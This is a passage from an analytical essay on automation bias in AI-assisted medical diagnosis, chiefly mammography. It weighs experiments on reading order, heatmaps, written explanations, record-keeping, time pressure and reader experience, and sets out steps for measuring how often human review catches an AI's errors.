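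The two rates also count different things. The AI-first rate includes every answer that matched the wrong suggestion, even if the radiologist would have made the same mistake alone. The human-first rate leaves out cases where the first impression already matched it. Radiologists probably got about 25 of the 180 first impressions wrong. If half of those matched the altered suggestion and the radiologists kept them, about 41% of the final human-first answers would match it, slightly more than in the AI-first cases.

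Xu and colleagues randomly assigned half of their participants to make a diagnosis, see the AI's answer and then answer again. The other half saw the AI's answer with the photograph, made a diagnosis, and then answered again with the AI's answer hidden. The two groups' final accuracy differed by only half a percentage point among lay people and 2 points among primary care physicians, and neither difference was statistically significant.

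Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this effect, though. The AI was wrong on an average of 2.5 of each physician's 12 cases. If seeing the AI first lowered accuracy on those cases by 10 points and changed nothing else, overall accuracy would fall by only about 2 points. The physicians' 95% confidence interval ran from 9 points in one direction to 5 in the other, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of that size.

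Xu and colleagues argue that clinicians should commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestion. They base this on the share of participants who were deferential, meaning that they got every case wrong in which the AI was wrong. Among physicians who saw explanations written by a language model, that share was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's suggestion came first, which they call clear evidence for their recommendation.

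It is weak evidence, because the 153 physicians were spread over eight conditions, about 19 in each, so a 19-point difference is roughly four people. It was also the largest difference among the four types of display. Since most of these physicians would have counted as deferential without looking at the AI, two groups of 19 could easily differ this much by chance. Among lay people, the deferential share was on average 8.4 points higher with AI-first, which was not statistically significant either.

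One experiment suggests the opposite. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) gave doctors 82 difficult case reports on hormone disorders and a language-model system that diagnosed 47 of the cases correctly. Five junior specialists made their own diagnoses, then reviewed the system's diagnoses and revised their own. Three other junior specialists and three residents had the system's answers from the start.

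We can calculate q for each doctor from the published percentages. The system got 35 cases wrong. Doctors who diagnosed first also got 32 to 35 of these wrong, so their q was between 91% and 100%. For doctors who had the system's answers from the start, q was between 60% and 91%. But the doctors who diagnosed first made better use of correct answers. They made errors on 4 to 10 of the 47 cases that the system got right, compared with 6 to 20 for the others.

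In this experiment, readers who diagnosed first agreed more closely with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. The order may not be the cause, because the groups were small and contained different people. Junior specialists working alone were right on only about a third of all 82 cases, so the difficulty of the cases probably explains much of the high q.

Whether the AI gives its opinion before or after the expert seems to matter little for average performance. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis both as a first opinion and as a second opinion.

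"Read first, then look" can still be useful advice, but for a narrower purpose. Doctors who commit to an answer can still abandon it once they see the AI's suggestion. Reading first should help more with errors of omission, which these experiments barely tested. The altered mammogram suggestions concerned only classification, Xu's participants looked at photographs of a visible skin problem, and Huang's doctors were given the findings in writing.

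If a hospital saves the readings its doctors make before seeing the AI's answer, it could also count how often they then give up a correct reading. Pesapane's team recommends documenting the radiologist's first impression in this way and using disagreements with the AI for teaching. Xu's results suggest that reading first would lose little of the benefit of correct advice, although the extra step takes time.

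### Heatmaps

An explanation could expose a wrong suggestion if the reasons plainly don't fit the image. In the Pesapane experiment, adding heatmaps cut how often readers followed altered suggestions from 36.1% to 17.8% in AI-first cases. In human-first cases, it cut how often they switched to them from 33.9% to 17.2%. The effect was smaller in statistical models that adjusted for other factors, where heatmaps lowered the odds by 44% and 39% respectively. If the starting rates were the same, those reductions would bring both rates to about 24%, a drop of roughly a third instead of a half.

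However, the heatmaps always came in the last of the three phases. By then, the radiologists had read each mammogram twice and had already used an AI that gave wrong suggestions 30% of the time. They may have followed fewer wrong suggestions because they knew the images better or had learned to distrust the AI. To separate these effects from that of the heatmaps, the researchers could have given half of the radiologists the heatmaps in the second phase and taken them away in the third.

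The way the researchers created the errors may also have made the heatmaps seem more helpful than they would be in practice. They shifted the AI's category, but the heatmap presumably still showed what had led to the model's original answer. A radiologist who saw a strongly highlighted mass beside a reassuring category might suspect an error. When a real model makes a mistake, the heatmap and the category come from the same faulty reading, so they are more likely to agree.

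There is no sign that the heatmaps kept the radiologists from benefiting from correct suggestions. On mammograms with unaltered suggestions, their accuracy was 86.2% without AI and 90.1% with AI and heatmaps. Practice could account for some of that gain, but they clearly weren't ignoring the AI altogether.

### Explanations in words

Written explanations have done worse. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned each lay person to one of four displays, so practice can't explain the differences between the displays.

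| What lay people saw with the AI's answer | Change when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images with the same diagnosis | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Explanation written by a language model | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The displays that helped most when the AI was right did the most harm when it was wrong, as we would expect if explanations made people follow the AI more without helping them tell good advice from bad. Compared with showing only the AI's confidence, written explanations added 4.8 points to the accuracy gained when the AI was right and 6.5 points to the accuracy lost when it was wrong. On these figures, explanations raise overall accuracy as long as the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. Almost any test of average performance would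 therefore show an improvement, even though people would catch fewer of the AI's errors.

The researchers' method helps explain why. A separate model made the diagnosis, and the researchers then prompted GPT-4V, a language model that can interpret images, to explain it. The prompt stated the diagnosis and instructed GPT-4V to list only reasons it was certain of. It left no room for disputing the diagnosis, so when the diagnosis was wrong, GPT-4V produced a confident argument for it. A product that prompted its language model for evidence for and against the diagnosis might do less damage.

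Physicians responded differently, although their scores were so close to the minimum that they would hide most of the harm from any display. Physicians' accuracy rose by 17.7 points overall when the AI's answers came with written explanations and by 25.8 points when they saw only the AI's confidence, but this difference could be due to chance. The written explanations did bring physicians' confidence more in line with their accuracy, which could help if it leads unsure physicians to ask a colleague.

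*Fool Me Once* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), an earlier experiment, tested clinicians with more relevant skills: 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays with an AI that suggested one finding per image, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. The suggestions came with no explanation for 20 images, a heatmap for 20, a written explanation for 20 and both for 20. The order of these conditions was random, which avoids the main weakness of the Pesapane experiment.

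When the AI was wrong, participants' accuracy with a written explanation alone was 6.2 points lower than with a heatmap and 7.3 points lower than with both together. They agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time with a written explanation alone, versus an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. Across right and wrong suggestions, the four conditions did not differ significantly. As in Xu's experiment, then, written explanations mainly increased agreement.

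Kayser and colleagues also had three radiologists rate how factually correct each explanation was, separately from whether the AI's suggestion was right. An explanation can accurately describe a cloudy area in the lung, for example, even when the AI names the wrong disease as its cause. Written explanations like this made participants about 10% more likely to agree with the wrong suggestion than if they had seen no explanation.

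Showing text and a heatmap together worked best when the explanations were good for right suggestions and poor for wrong ones. Accuracy was then 6.3 points higher than with no explanation. When explanation quality didn't match the AI's accuracy, the combined display appeared to do harm. Its value therefore depends on the AI explaining its wrong suggestions poorly, which nobody can guarantee for a new product.

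Participants preferred the written explanations and ranked heatmaps last. They also guessed that the AI with heatmaps was less accurate, although all four displays used the same model. A hospital that chose a product by asking doctors which display they liked could easily end up with the one whose wrong suggestions they are most likely to follow.

Heatmaps may be safer partly because they leave more work to the reader, showing where the model found something without giving reasons to think it is cancer. But for wrong suggestions as a whole, the significant differences that Kayser and colleagues report are between written text and the displays with a heatmap. These differences don't show that a heatmap is much better than no explanation, so the halving in the Pesapane experiment still lacks support from an experiment with a fair order.

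### What the screen shows and what the hospital keeps

In their chest X-ray experiment, Bernstein and colleagues told radiologists either that the AI's results would stay on record or that they would be deleted. In one session, the supposed AI also drew a box around the suspicious area whenever it called an image abnormal.

| Condition | Missed cancers when the label was "Normal" | Unneeded CT scans when the label was "Abnormal" |
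|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Results kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Results deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Results kept, box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

When the results stayed on record, missed cancers fell from 33.0% to 20.7% in the session that added the box. This is strange, because the box appeared only on images labeled "Abnormal". A cancer labeled "Normal" had no box in either session, so the radiologists saw the same display both times.

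Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved effort on other images, leaving the radiologists more attention for the unmarked ones. Practice seems at least as likely an explanation, because the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were reading the same 90 X-rays for the fourth time. The difference is also only two or three readings out of 20.

When there was a box, the radiologists caught more of the cancers that the AI had correctly labeled abnormal, so the box didn't stop them from benefiting from correct advice. This improvement could also have come from practice.

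The comparison between kept and deleted results is fairer because three of the five radiologists did the kept-results session first and the other two did the deleted-results session first. Telling them that the results would be deleted reduced unneeded CT scans from 86.0% to 80.5%, which was statistically significant. Missed cancers fell from 33.0% to 26.7%, which could be chance. Both changes are small compared with the overall effect of the wrong labels.

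A record might make radiologists reluctant to overrule an AI warning, because a lawyer could cite the stored warning if the patient turns out to have cancer. Nobody in the experiment faced this risk, so a real record could have a larger effect.

Deleting the AI's results would still be a poor remedy. The gain is modest, and a hospital without the results couldn't later identify the cases the AI got wrong, so it couldn't measure q. The radiologists did better with correct AI labels than without AI, whether the results were kept or deleted, but this doesn't show whether deletion reduced the benefit.

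Dratsch recommends a different kind of accountability, in which users feel accountable for their own decisions. He thinks this makes them less prone to automation bias (RSNA, *AI bias may impair accuracy*). His view is compatible with Bernstein's result if the effect of keeping a record depends on what it covers. If a hospital reviews only the cases where a doctor overruled the AI, doctors have a reason to agree with it. Also reviewing cases where doctors accepted a wrong suggestion would give them a reason to check the AI's suggestions.

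Dratsch also suggests showing the probability of each output. This would help doctors discount wrong advice only if the AI assigns lower probabilities to its wrong outputs. If it often assigns them high probabilities, showing those probabilities makes the mistakes harder to reject.

### Time pressure

The ten-second countdown in the tumor-cell experiment led pathologists to give the AI more weight, but they did not change more correct answers to wrong ones. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe but not more frequent. When the pathologists switched to a wrong answer, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it.

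Each average comes from just 19 estimates that varied widely, so a difference of this size could easily be chance. The difference also doesn't matter for the genetic test, since an estimate on the wrong side of the 25% threshold leads to the same decision whether it is off by 19 points or 28.

Even the increase in the weight on the AI's prediction is uncertain. The countdown made the pathologists' unaided estimates less accurate, and less accurate first estimates predict the final ones less well. A regression then gives less weight to the first estimate and more to the AI's prediction, even if the countdown didn't make the pathologists pay more attention to the AI.

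If hurried pathologists do rely more on the AI, this has benefits as well as drawbacks. The AI reduced their average error from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The larger improvement under time pressure could be chance, but people with less time to look would plausibly gain more from decent advice. Giving doctors more time might therefore lower q but also reduce how much the AI helps them.

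A countdown on each image also differs from the usual pressure in a hospital, which comes from a long list of patients. A pathologist with 60 cases left can choose which ones to hurry, and might spend the least time on those where the AI's answer looks plausible.

### Confidence and experience

Doctors who are sure of their first answer tend to keep it, as the experts in the skin cancer experiment by Tschandl and colleagues did. Rosbach and colleagues found a weaker pattern among pathologists. On their 0-to-1 measure of reliance, scores were about 0.12 lower for the most confident first estimates than for the least confident ones.

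Reliance was higher when participants were more confident after seeing the AI, by up to about 0.32 between the bottom and top of the confidence scale. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that feeling reassured makes people rely on the AI, but agreeing with the AI could equally make people feel reassured. In *Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice* (2025), which tested an AI for retinal images, participants became more confident when the AI agreed with them and less confident when it didn't. If confidence is mostly a result of agreement, a doctor's certainty after seeing the AI is weak evidence that the answer is right.

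Less experienced readers did worse with wrong advice in nearly every experiment that compared groups.

| Experiment | Measure when the AI was wrong | Least experienced | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, mammograms | Wrong category | 80% | 55% |
| Pesapane and colleagues, AI-first | Followed the suggestion | 42% | 30% |
| Pesapane and colleagues, human-first | Gave up a correct answer | 38% | 28% |
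| Doctors in training, written cases | Wrong management | 55% | 11% |
| Brain scans with false marks | Right answers lost | 63% | None |
| Rainey and colleagues, bone X-rays | Fall in accuracy | 9.6 points | 4.3 points |

Each of these results is weak evidence on its own, because the most experienced group often had only two to five people. Researchers also cannot assign experience at random, so experienced doctors may differ from beginners in other ways. But the direction of the effect is the same across different tasks, products and kinds of error, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

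The table combines two advantages of experience. Experts make fewer mistakes on their own, which lowers b, and they may be harder to sway, which lowers d. The brain scans separate these advantages best because both groups made the same number of errors on them without AI, so the whole difference between the groups came from the marks. The results on the written cases probably reflect knowledge of the rules more than resistance to wrong suggestions.

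Experience could also lead doctors to reject good advice. In the retinal experiment, trainees changed 75.4% of their decisions when they disagreed with the AI, whether the AI was right or wrong, while experts changed 42.6%. Participants who kept their answers despite disagreeing with the AI were wrong more than five times as often as they were right. Among all unchanged decisions, 19.5% were errors that the AI could have corrected, and only 3.5% were correct answers kept against a wrong suggestion.

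Those percentages combine trainees and experts, so they don't show that experts were too stubborn. Experts are also right more often than trainees when they disagree with the AI, so they should change their minds less often. Still, Rosbach and colleagues reasonably warn that experienced pathologists may underuse accurate advice. Their measure of reliance, which covered both good and bad advice, was about 0.18 lower for pathologists with more than 15 years' experience than for those with less than five.

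The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues shows no such drawback, since the very experienced radiologists also did slightly better than the inexperienced ones when the suggestion was right, though they may have already known more of the answers. They still got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong, so assigning the most senior doctor to check the AI would reduce the problem without solving it.

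The display may matter as much as seniority. With heatmaps, the least experienced pair in the Pesapane experiment followed 20.0% of the altered suggestions in AI-first cases, fewer than the 30.0% that the most experienced pair followed without heatmaps. If practice didn't cause most of the improvement seen with heatmaps, a hospital could gain more from adding them than from assigning more experienced readers.

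## How far do these numbers carry over to everyday practice?

In the Dratsch, Pesapane and British mammography experiments, the AI was wrong on 30% to 47% of cases, and nobody's health depended on the answers. In two of them, at least half of the women had cancer. A screening clinic differs in all three respects. In practice, most of these differences probably make the conditional error probability, q, higher for cancers that the AI misses, and most make it lower for false alarms.

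### Natural errors fall on harder cases

Experimenters who plant AI errors usually put them on ordinary images. Bernstein and colleagues chose images that radiologists were likely to read correctly. A real product makes its own mistakes, and the best evidence on which images it gets wrong comes from Norway. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025) ran a commercial AI on past examinations that two radiologists had each read without AI. They counted a cancer as missed by the radiologists if it was an interval cancer, meaning one found within two years of a screening that had not detected it.

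The table, calculated from their figures, shows what happens if the AI flags the most suspicious 1%, 3% or 10% of examinations. The radiologists missed 23% of the 7,789 cancers.

| Examinations flagged | Cancers the AI missed | Of those, also missed by the radiologists | Unaided error rate (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 3,847 | 1,665 | 43% |
| Top 3% | 2,574 | 1,468 | 57% |
| Top 10% | 1,551 | 1,120 | 72% |

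When the AI flagged the top 3%, the radiologists missed 57% of the cancers it missed and 7% of those it flagged. Their overall error rate of 23% is a poor estimate of b, as was the case with Küper's dermatologists.

The table also shows why a better AI helps less than you would expect from its score alone. When the AI flags 10% of examinations instead of 3%, it misses 40% fewer cancers, but the number missed by both the AI and the human readers falls by only 24%, because the cancers the AI still misses are also harder for people to detect.

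These values of b are too high as a measure of human error, because some interval cancers weren't visible at screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists look back at 119 interval cancers from a Swiss program, and only 31% showed visible signs. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* reviewed 46 cancers in a similar way and found at least some sign in 59%, so the share depends heavily on who looks and how faint a sign counts.

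If 31% of the Norwegian interval cancers were visible, b would be about 29% for the cancers the AI missed and 2% for those it flagged. The true gap may be smaller, because the AI presumably flagged more of the visible cancers, but the shared difficulty is unlikely to disappear.

Readers also seem more likely to give way to the AI on hard cases. When Al-Bazzaz and colleagues showed radiologists the AI's output, the radiologists dropped 39% of the suspicions they had rated 3 on a five-point scale, but only 4% of those they had rated higher. Many of those changes were correct. But a radiologist who is only mildly suspicious of a faint cancer would also rate it 3, so natural errors probably raise both b and the switch-to-wrong rate.

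### Rare cancers and rare mistakes

Fewer than 8 in 1,000 of the Norwegian examinations involved a cancer. Readers who expect cancer to be this rare need stronger evidence before they recall anyone. That fits the Al-Bazzaz experiment, where radiologists reading without AI missed fewer of the cancers than ordinary screening had, but recalled far more of the healthy women. Everyday practice therefore has a higher b for missed cancers and a much lower b for false alarms. The screening radiologists also knew about symptoms and earlier biopsies, which may explain some of the difference.

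The AI may influence readers less in practice, though, because part of its influence in the laboratory was probably a general push toward recalling fewer women, and readers in a clinic already recall few. The dependence fraction, d, would then fall while b rises, and the net effect on q for missed cancers could be small.

The AI's mistakes are rare, which raises q. With the top 3% flagged, the Norwegian AI would have been wrong on 2.7% of examinations, and only about 1 unflagged examination in 380 involved a cancer. In Yaniv and Kleinberger's experiment, people gave a good advisor twice as much weight as a poor one, and radiologists who have seen hundreds of correct all-clears likewise have good reason to give the AI more weight. They also get little feedback when an all-clear is wrong, because the cancer may not appear for a year or more. In an editorial quoted by Hall, the radiologist Paola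 Clauser warns that even experienced readers who are used to a good system might overlook a change in its performance.

None of the mammography experiments described earlier varied how often the AI was wrong, so the size of this effect is unknown. Dratsch and colleagues built trust with ten correct suggestions, far fewer than a reader would see in a year of routine use.

It's harder to say how the lack of real patients affects the results. A radiologist who could be responsible for a missed cancer may look more carefully than a study volunteer, but she also has a long list of scans to get through.

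Clinics also have information that many experiments left out, especially earlier mammograms of the same woman. A change since the last screening is evidence that the AI may not have used, so it should lower q by helping radiologists catch what the AI missed. But it can also mislead them, as happened when British readers reviewed an AI's alarms.

### Correct alarms that radiologists rejected

The ScreenTrustCAD trial in Sweden seems to contradict the idea that radiologists defer to AI. Two radiologists and an AI each read the mammograms of 54,991 women, and radiologists discussed whether to recall a woman if any of the three flagged her mammogram. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the results.

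| Who flagged the mammogram | Women recalled | Recalled women who had cancer |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| Both radiologists and the AI | 82.6% | 34.2% |

For every 1,000 mammograms that only the AI flagged, the radiologists recalled 46 women and found about 10 cancers. For every 1,000 that only one radiologist flagged, they recalled 142 women and found about 5. They were less willing to act on the AI's flags, even though those flags led them to find more cancers.

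The trial's researchers suggest that radiologists rely less on AI than on a colleague, but acknowledge that the AI may have flagged less obvious signs. The comparison is also uneven. When only the AI flagged a mammogram, two radiologists had already seen nothing worth flagging, whereas when only one radiologist flagged it, just one other radiologist and the AI had disagreed.

We also can't tell from the 22% how many cancers the radiologists would have found by recalling more women. They presumably recalled the most suspicious cases first, so further recalls would have found cancer less often. The researchers planned to count interval cancers among the women who weren't recalled, which would be a much better test.

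Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) have some of that follow-up in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. They used past mammograms from two London screening centers, replaced the second human reader with an AI, and had 22 readers work in pairs to settle the cases that needed arbitration. The readers overruled the AI's correct recommendation to recall 93 women with cancer. Ordinary screening had found 13 of these cancers at the time. Another 28 had appeared between screenings, and 52 had turned up at the next screening three years later.

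Some of these alarms were right only by luck, because the AI had failed to mark the cancer correctly in 36 of the 84 women for whom the researchers knew its location. Earlier mammograms were available for 75% of the 93 women, compared with 51% of all the arbitrated cases in the AI arm, so readers may have dismissed a real cancer because an older image looked reassuring.

Most of the rejections were correct. Based on the published percentages, arbitration in the AI arm cleared about 3,900 healthy women and about 117 women with cancer, a ratio of 33 to 1. Those totals include some women flagged by the human first reader.

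### Doubting alarms while trusting silence

Radiologists can rely too little on an AI's flags and too much on the absence of a flag, because the flags are much less often correct. When the top 3% of the Norwegian examinations were flagged, only 17% of the flags were for women with cancer, but 99.7% of the unflagged women had no cancer diagnosed within two years. A radiologist who uses this AI for a year will learn that its flags are usually false alarms and that the women it doesn't flag almost never have cancer. Radiologists can learn the same from other products, such as one covered by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), which rated more than half of examinations as low risk but raised many more false alarms than radiologists did.

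Both habits also lead to the same decision, not recalling the woman, whether the radiologist dismisses an alarm or drops a suspicion because the AI marked nothing. That decision is usually correct, since nearly everyone who comes for screening is healthy, and it takes less work than a recall.

ScreenTrustCAD could detect only the first habit. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the radiologists read without seeing the AI's results. They saw its flags only at the discussion, so the absence of a flag could not have made anyone search less. The trial is therefore good evidence that q for false alarms can be low in practice, but not evidence about missed cancers in a clinic where the AI's marks are on the screen from the start.

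### What the randomized trials add

MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, showed radiologists the AI's marks. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with ordinary double reading. The ratio is 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so AI support could reduce interval cancers by about a third or increase them by nearly a fifth. There were 75 invasive interval cancers with AI and 89 without.

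This is the strongest evidence that AI support can work well overall, and it limits how bad the shared failures can be. The 1.55 per 1,000 includes any cancer that both the AI and the radiologists missed and that appeared before the next screening. But q can't be calculated from the trial without knowing how many cancers the AI missed. Results can be good even when q is high, if the AI misses few cancers.

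Researchers could estimate q and b by running the same AI on the stored mammograms from both groups. They would then compare how often radiologists with and without AI support missed the cancers that the AI missed. Because the groups were randomly assigned, these cancers should be similarly hard to detect in both.

The result would still apply only to MASAI's way of working, which Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026) describe in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, looking first without the AI's marks and then with them. Looking first without the marks may have protected radiologists from being swayed when the AI marked nothing. But when the AI scored a cancer too low, only one radiologist read the examination, so human review was weakest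 where the AI was wrong, even if its advice influenced nobody.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, notes that the randomized evidence of higher cancer detection comes from one trial of one product in one country. A much larger British trial, EDITH, has begun recruiting nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will last three years, so it won't settle these questions soon.

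### How uncertain the laboratory figures are

Even as descriptions of the laboratory, the published rates are less precise than they look. In the Pesapane experiment, radiologists followed 65 of 180 altered suggestions in the AI-first cases, or 36.1%. The standard formula for a 95% confidence interval gives

0.361 ± 1.96 × √(0.361 × 0.639 / 180)

which is about 29% to 43%. But the formula assumes 180 independent readings, and these came from six people. If one of them happened to be unusually trusting, about 30 of the readings would be affected together.

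Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the variance by a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of readings per person, 30, and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between people. If ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 2.45, and the 180 readings are equivalent to only about 73 independent ones. Because there are only six people, the multiplier should also rise from 1.96 to about 2.57. The interval then becomes 22% to 51%, or 18% to 54% if ρ is 0.10.

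The true ρ could be small. The three pairs of radiologists followed about 42%, 37% and 30% of the altered suggestions, and chance alone would produce differences of roughly that size. But averaging two people can hide a large difference between them, and AuntMinnieEurope reports that the researchers urge caution about the results by experience level. The 180 readings also covered at most 60 different mammograms, which adds uncertainty not included in the design effect above.

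The experiment by Dratsch and colleagues used too few mammograms to give a precise error rate. The 27 radiologists gave 324 answers to wrong suggestions, and about 73% of the answers were wrong. If the answers were independent, the interval would be 69% to 78%. However, they all concern the same 12 mammograms, so one unusual mammogram can move the overall rate by up to 8 percentage points. If the error rate varied between mammograms with a standard deviation of 25 points, which is a guess, the interval would be 58% to 89%. Adding a thousand radiologists would barely narrow it. The British experiment had a similar problem, with 14 missed cancers, and the experiment by Bernstein and colleagues had only 4.

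### How to put a number on a human check

An analyst estimating q for a particular clinic should measure it there as far as possible. These steps are written for mammography but would work for other tasks.

1. Measure b on the AI's own errors. Run the exact version of the product on stored examinations from the clinic's own patients, find the ones it gets wrong, and count how often readers without AI also got them wrong. Local data matter because accuracy varies so much. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* estimates that the AUC in a new setting could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96. For missed cancers, ask radiologists who know the outcome whether the cancer was visible, and report b with and without the invisible ones.

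2. Measure q in the real workflow, with the usual screen, order of reading, workload and number of readers. The best method is to run the AI on every examination but, for a random share, hide its output until the reader has recorded a decision. The hidden share gives a fresh b, and the rest gives q under the same conditions. Pesapane advises radiologists to record every disagreement with the AI, which is useful but leaves out the cases where both are wrong together. To find those, the clinic has to follow up the women whom both had cleared.

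3. Keep misses and false alarms separate. With the top 3% flagged, the Norwegian AI would have produced about 25 false alarms and 2.5 missed cancers per 1,000 examinations. A combined q would almost entirely describe the false alarms, and could look excellent while readers caught very few of the missed cancers.

4. Report an interval that allows for the number of readers and the number of cases. An interval of about 10 points either way requires roughly 100 independent AI misses. At the Norwegian rate, that means about 40,000 examinations read with the AI, followed by two years of waiting for interval cancers. Most clinics would have to pool their data or test their readers on a stored set of the product's errors. Until then, a provisional range is possible. If b is between 29% and 57%, as in Norway, and d is between 0.2 and 0.55, as in the experiments on missed cancers, q is between 43%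 and 81%. This range is a rough guide, because the Norwegian b comes from two readers and most of the values of d come from single readers.

5. Repeat the measurements after every software update, including updates that improve the AI. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of one product. The newer version gave its top risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share stayed at about 45%. The update therefore halved the AI's misses among cancers that people were catching anyway and did nothing for the rest. If anything below the top score counts as a miss, and the two kinds of cancer are as common as in Hovda's data, b on the AI's misses would rise from 56% to 72%. An analyst who kept the old figure would overestimate how many of the new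 version's misses the radiologists would catch.
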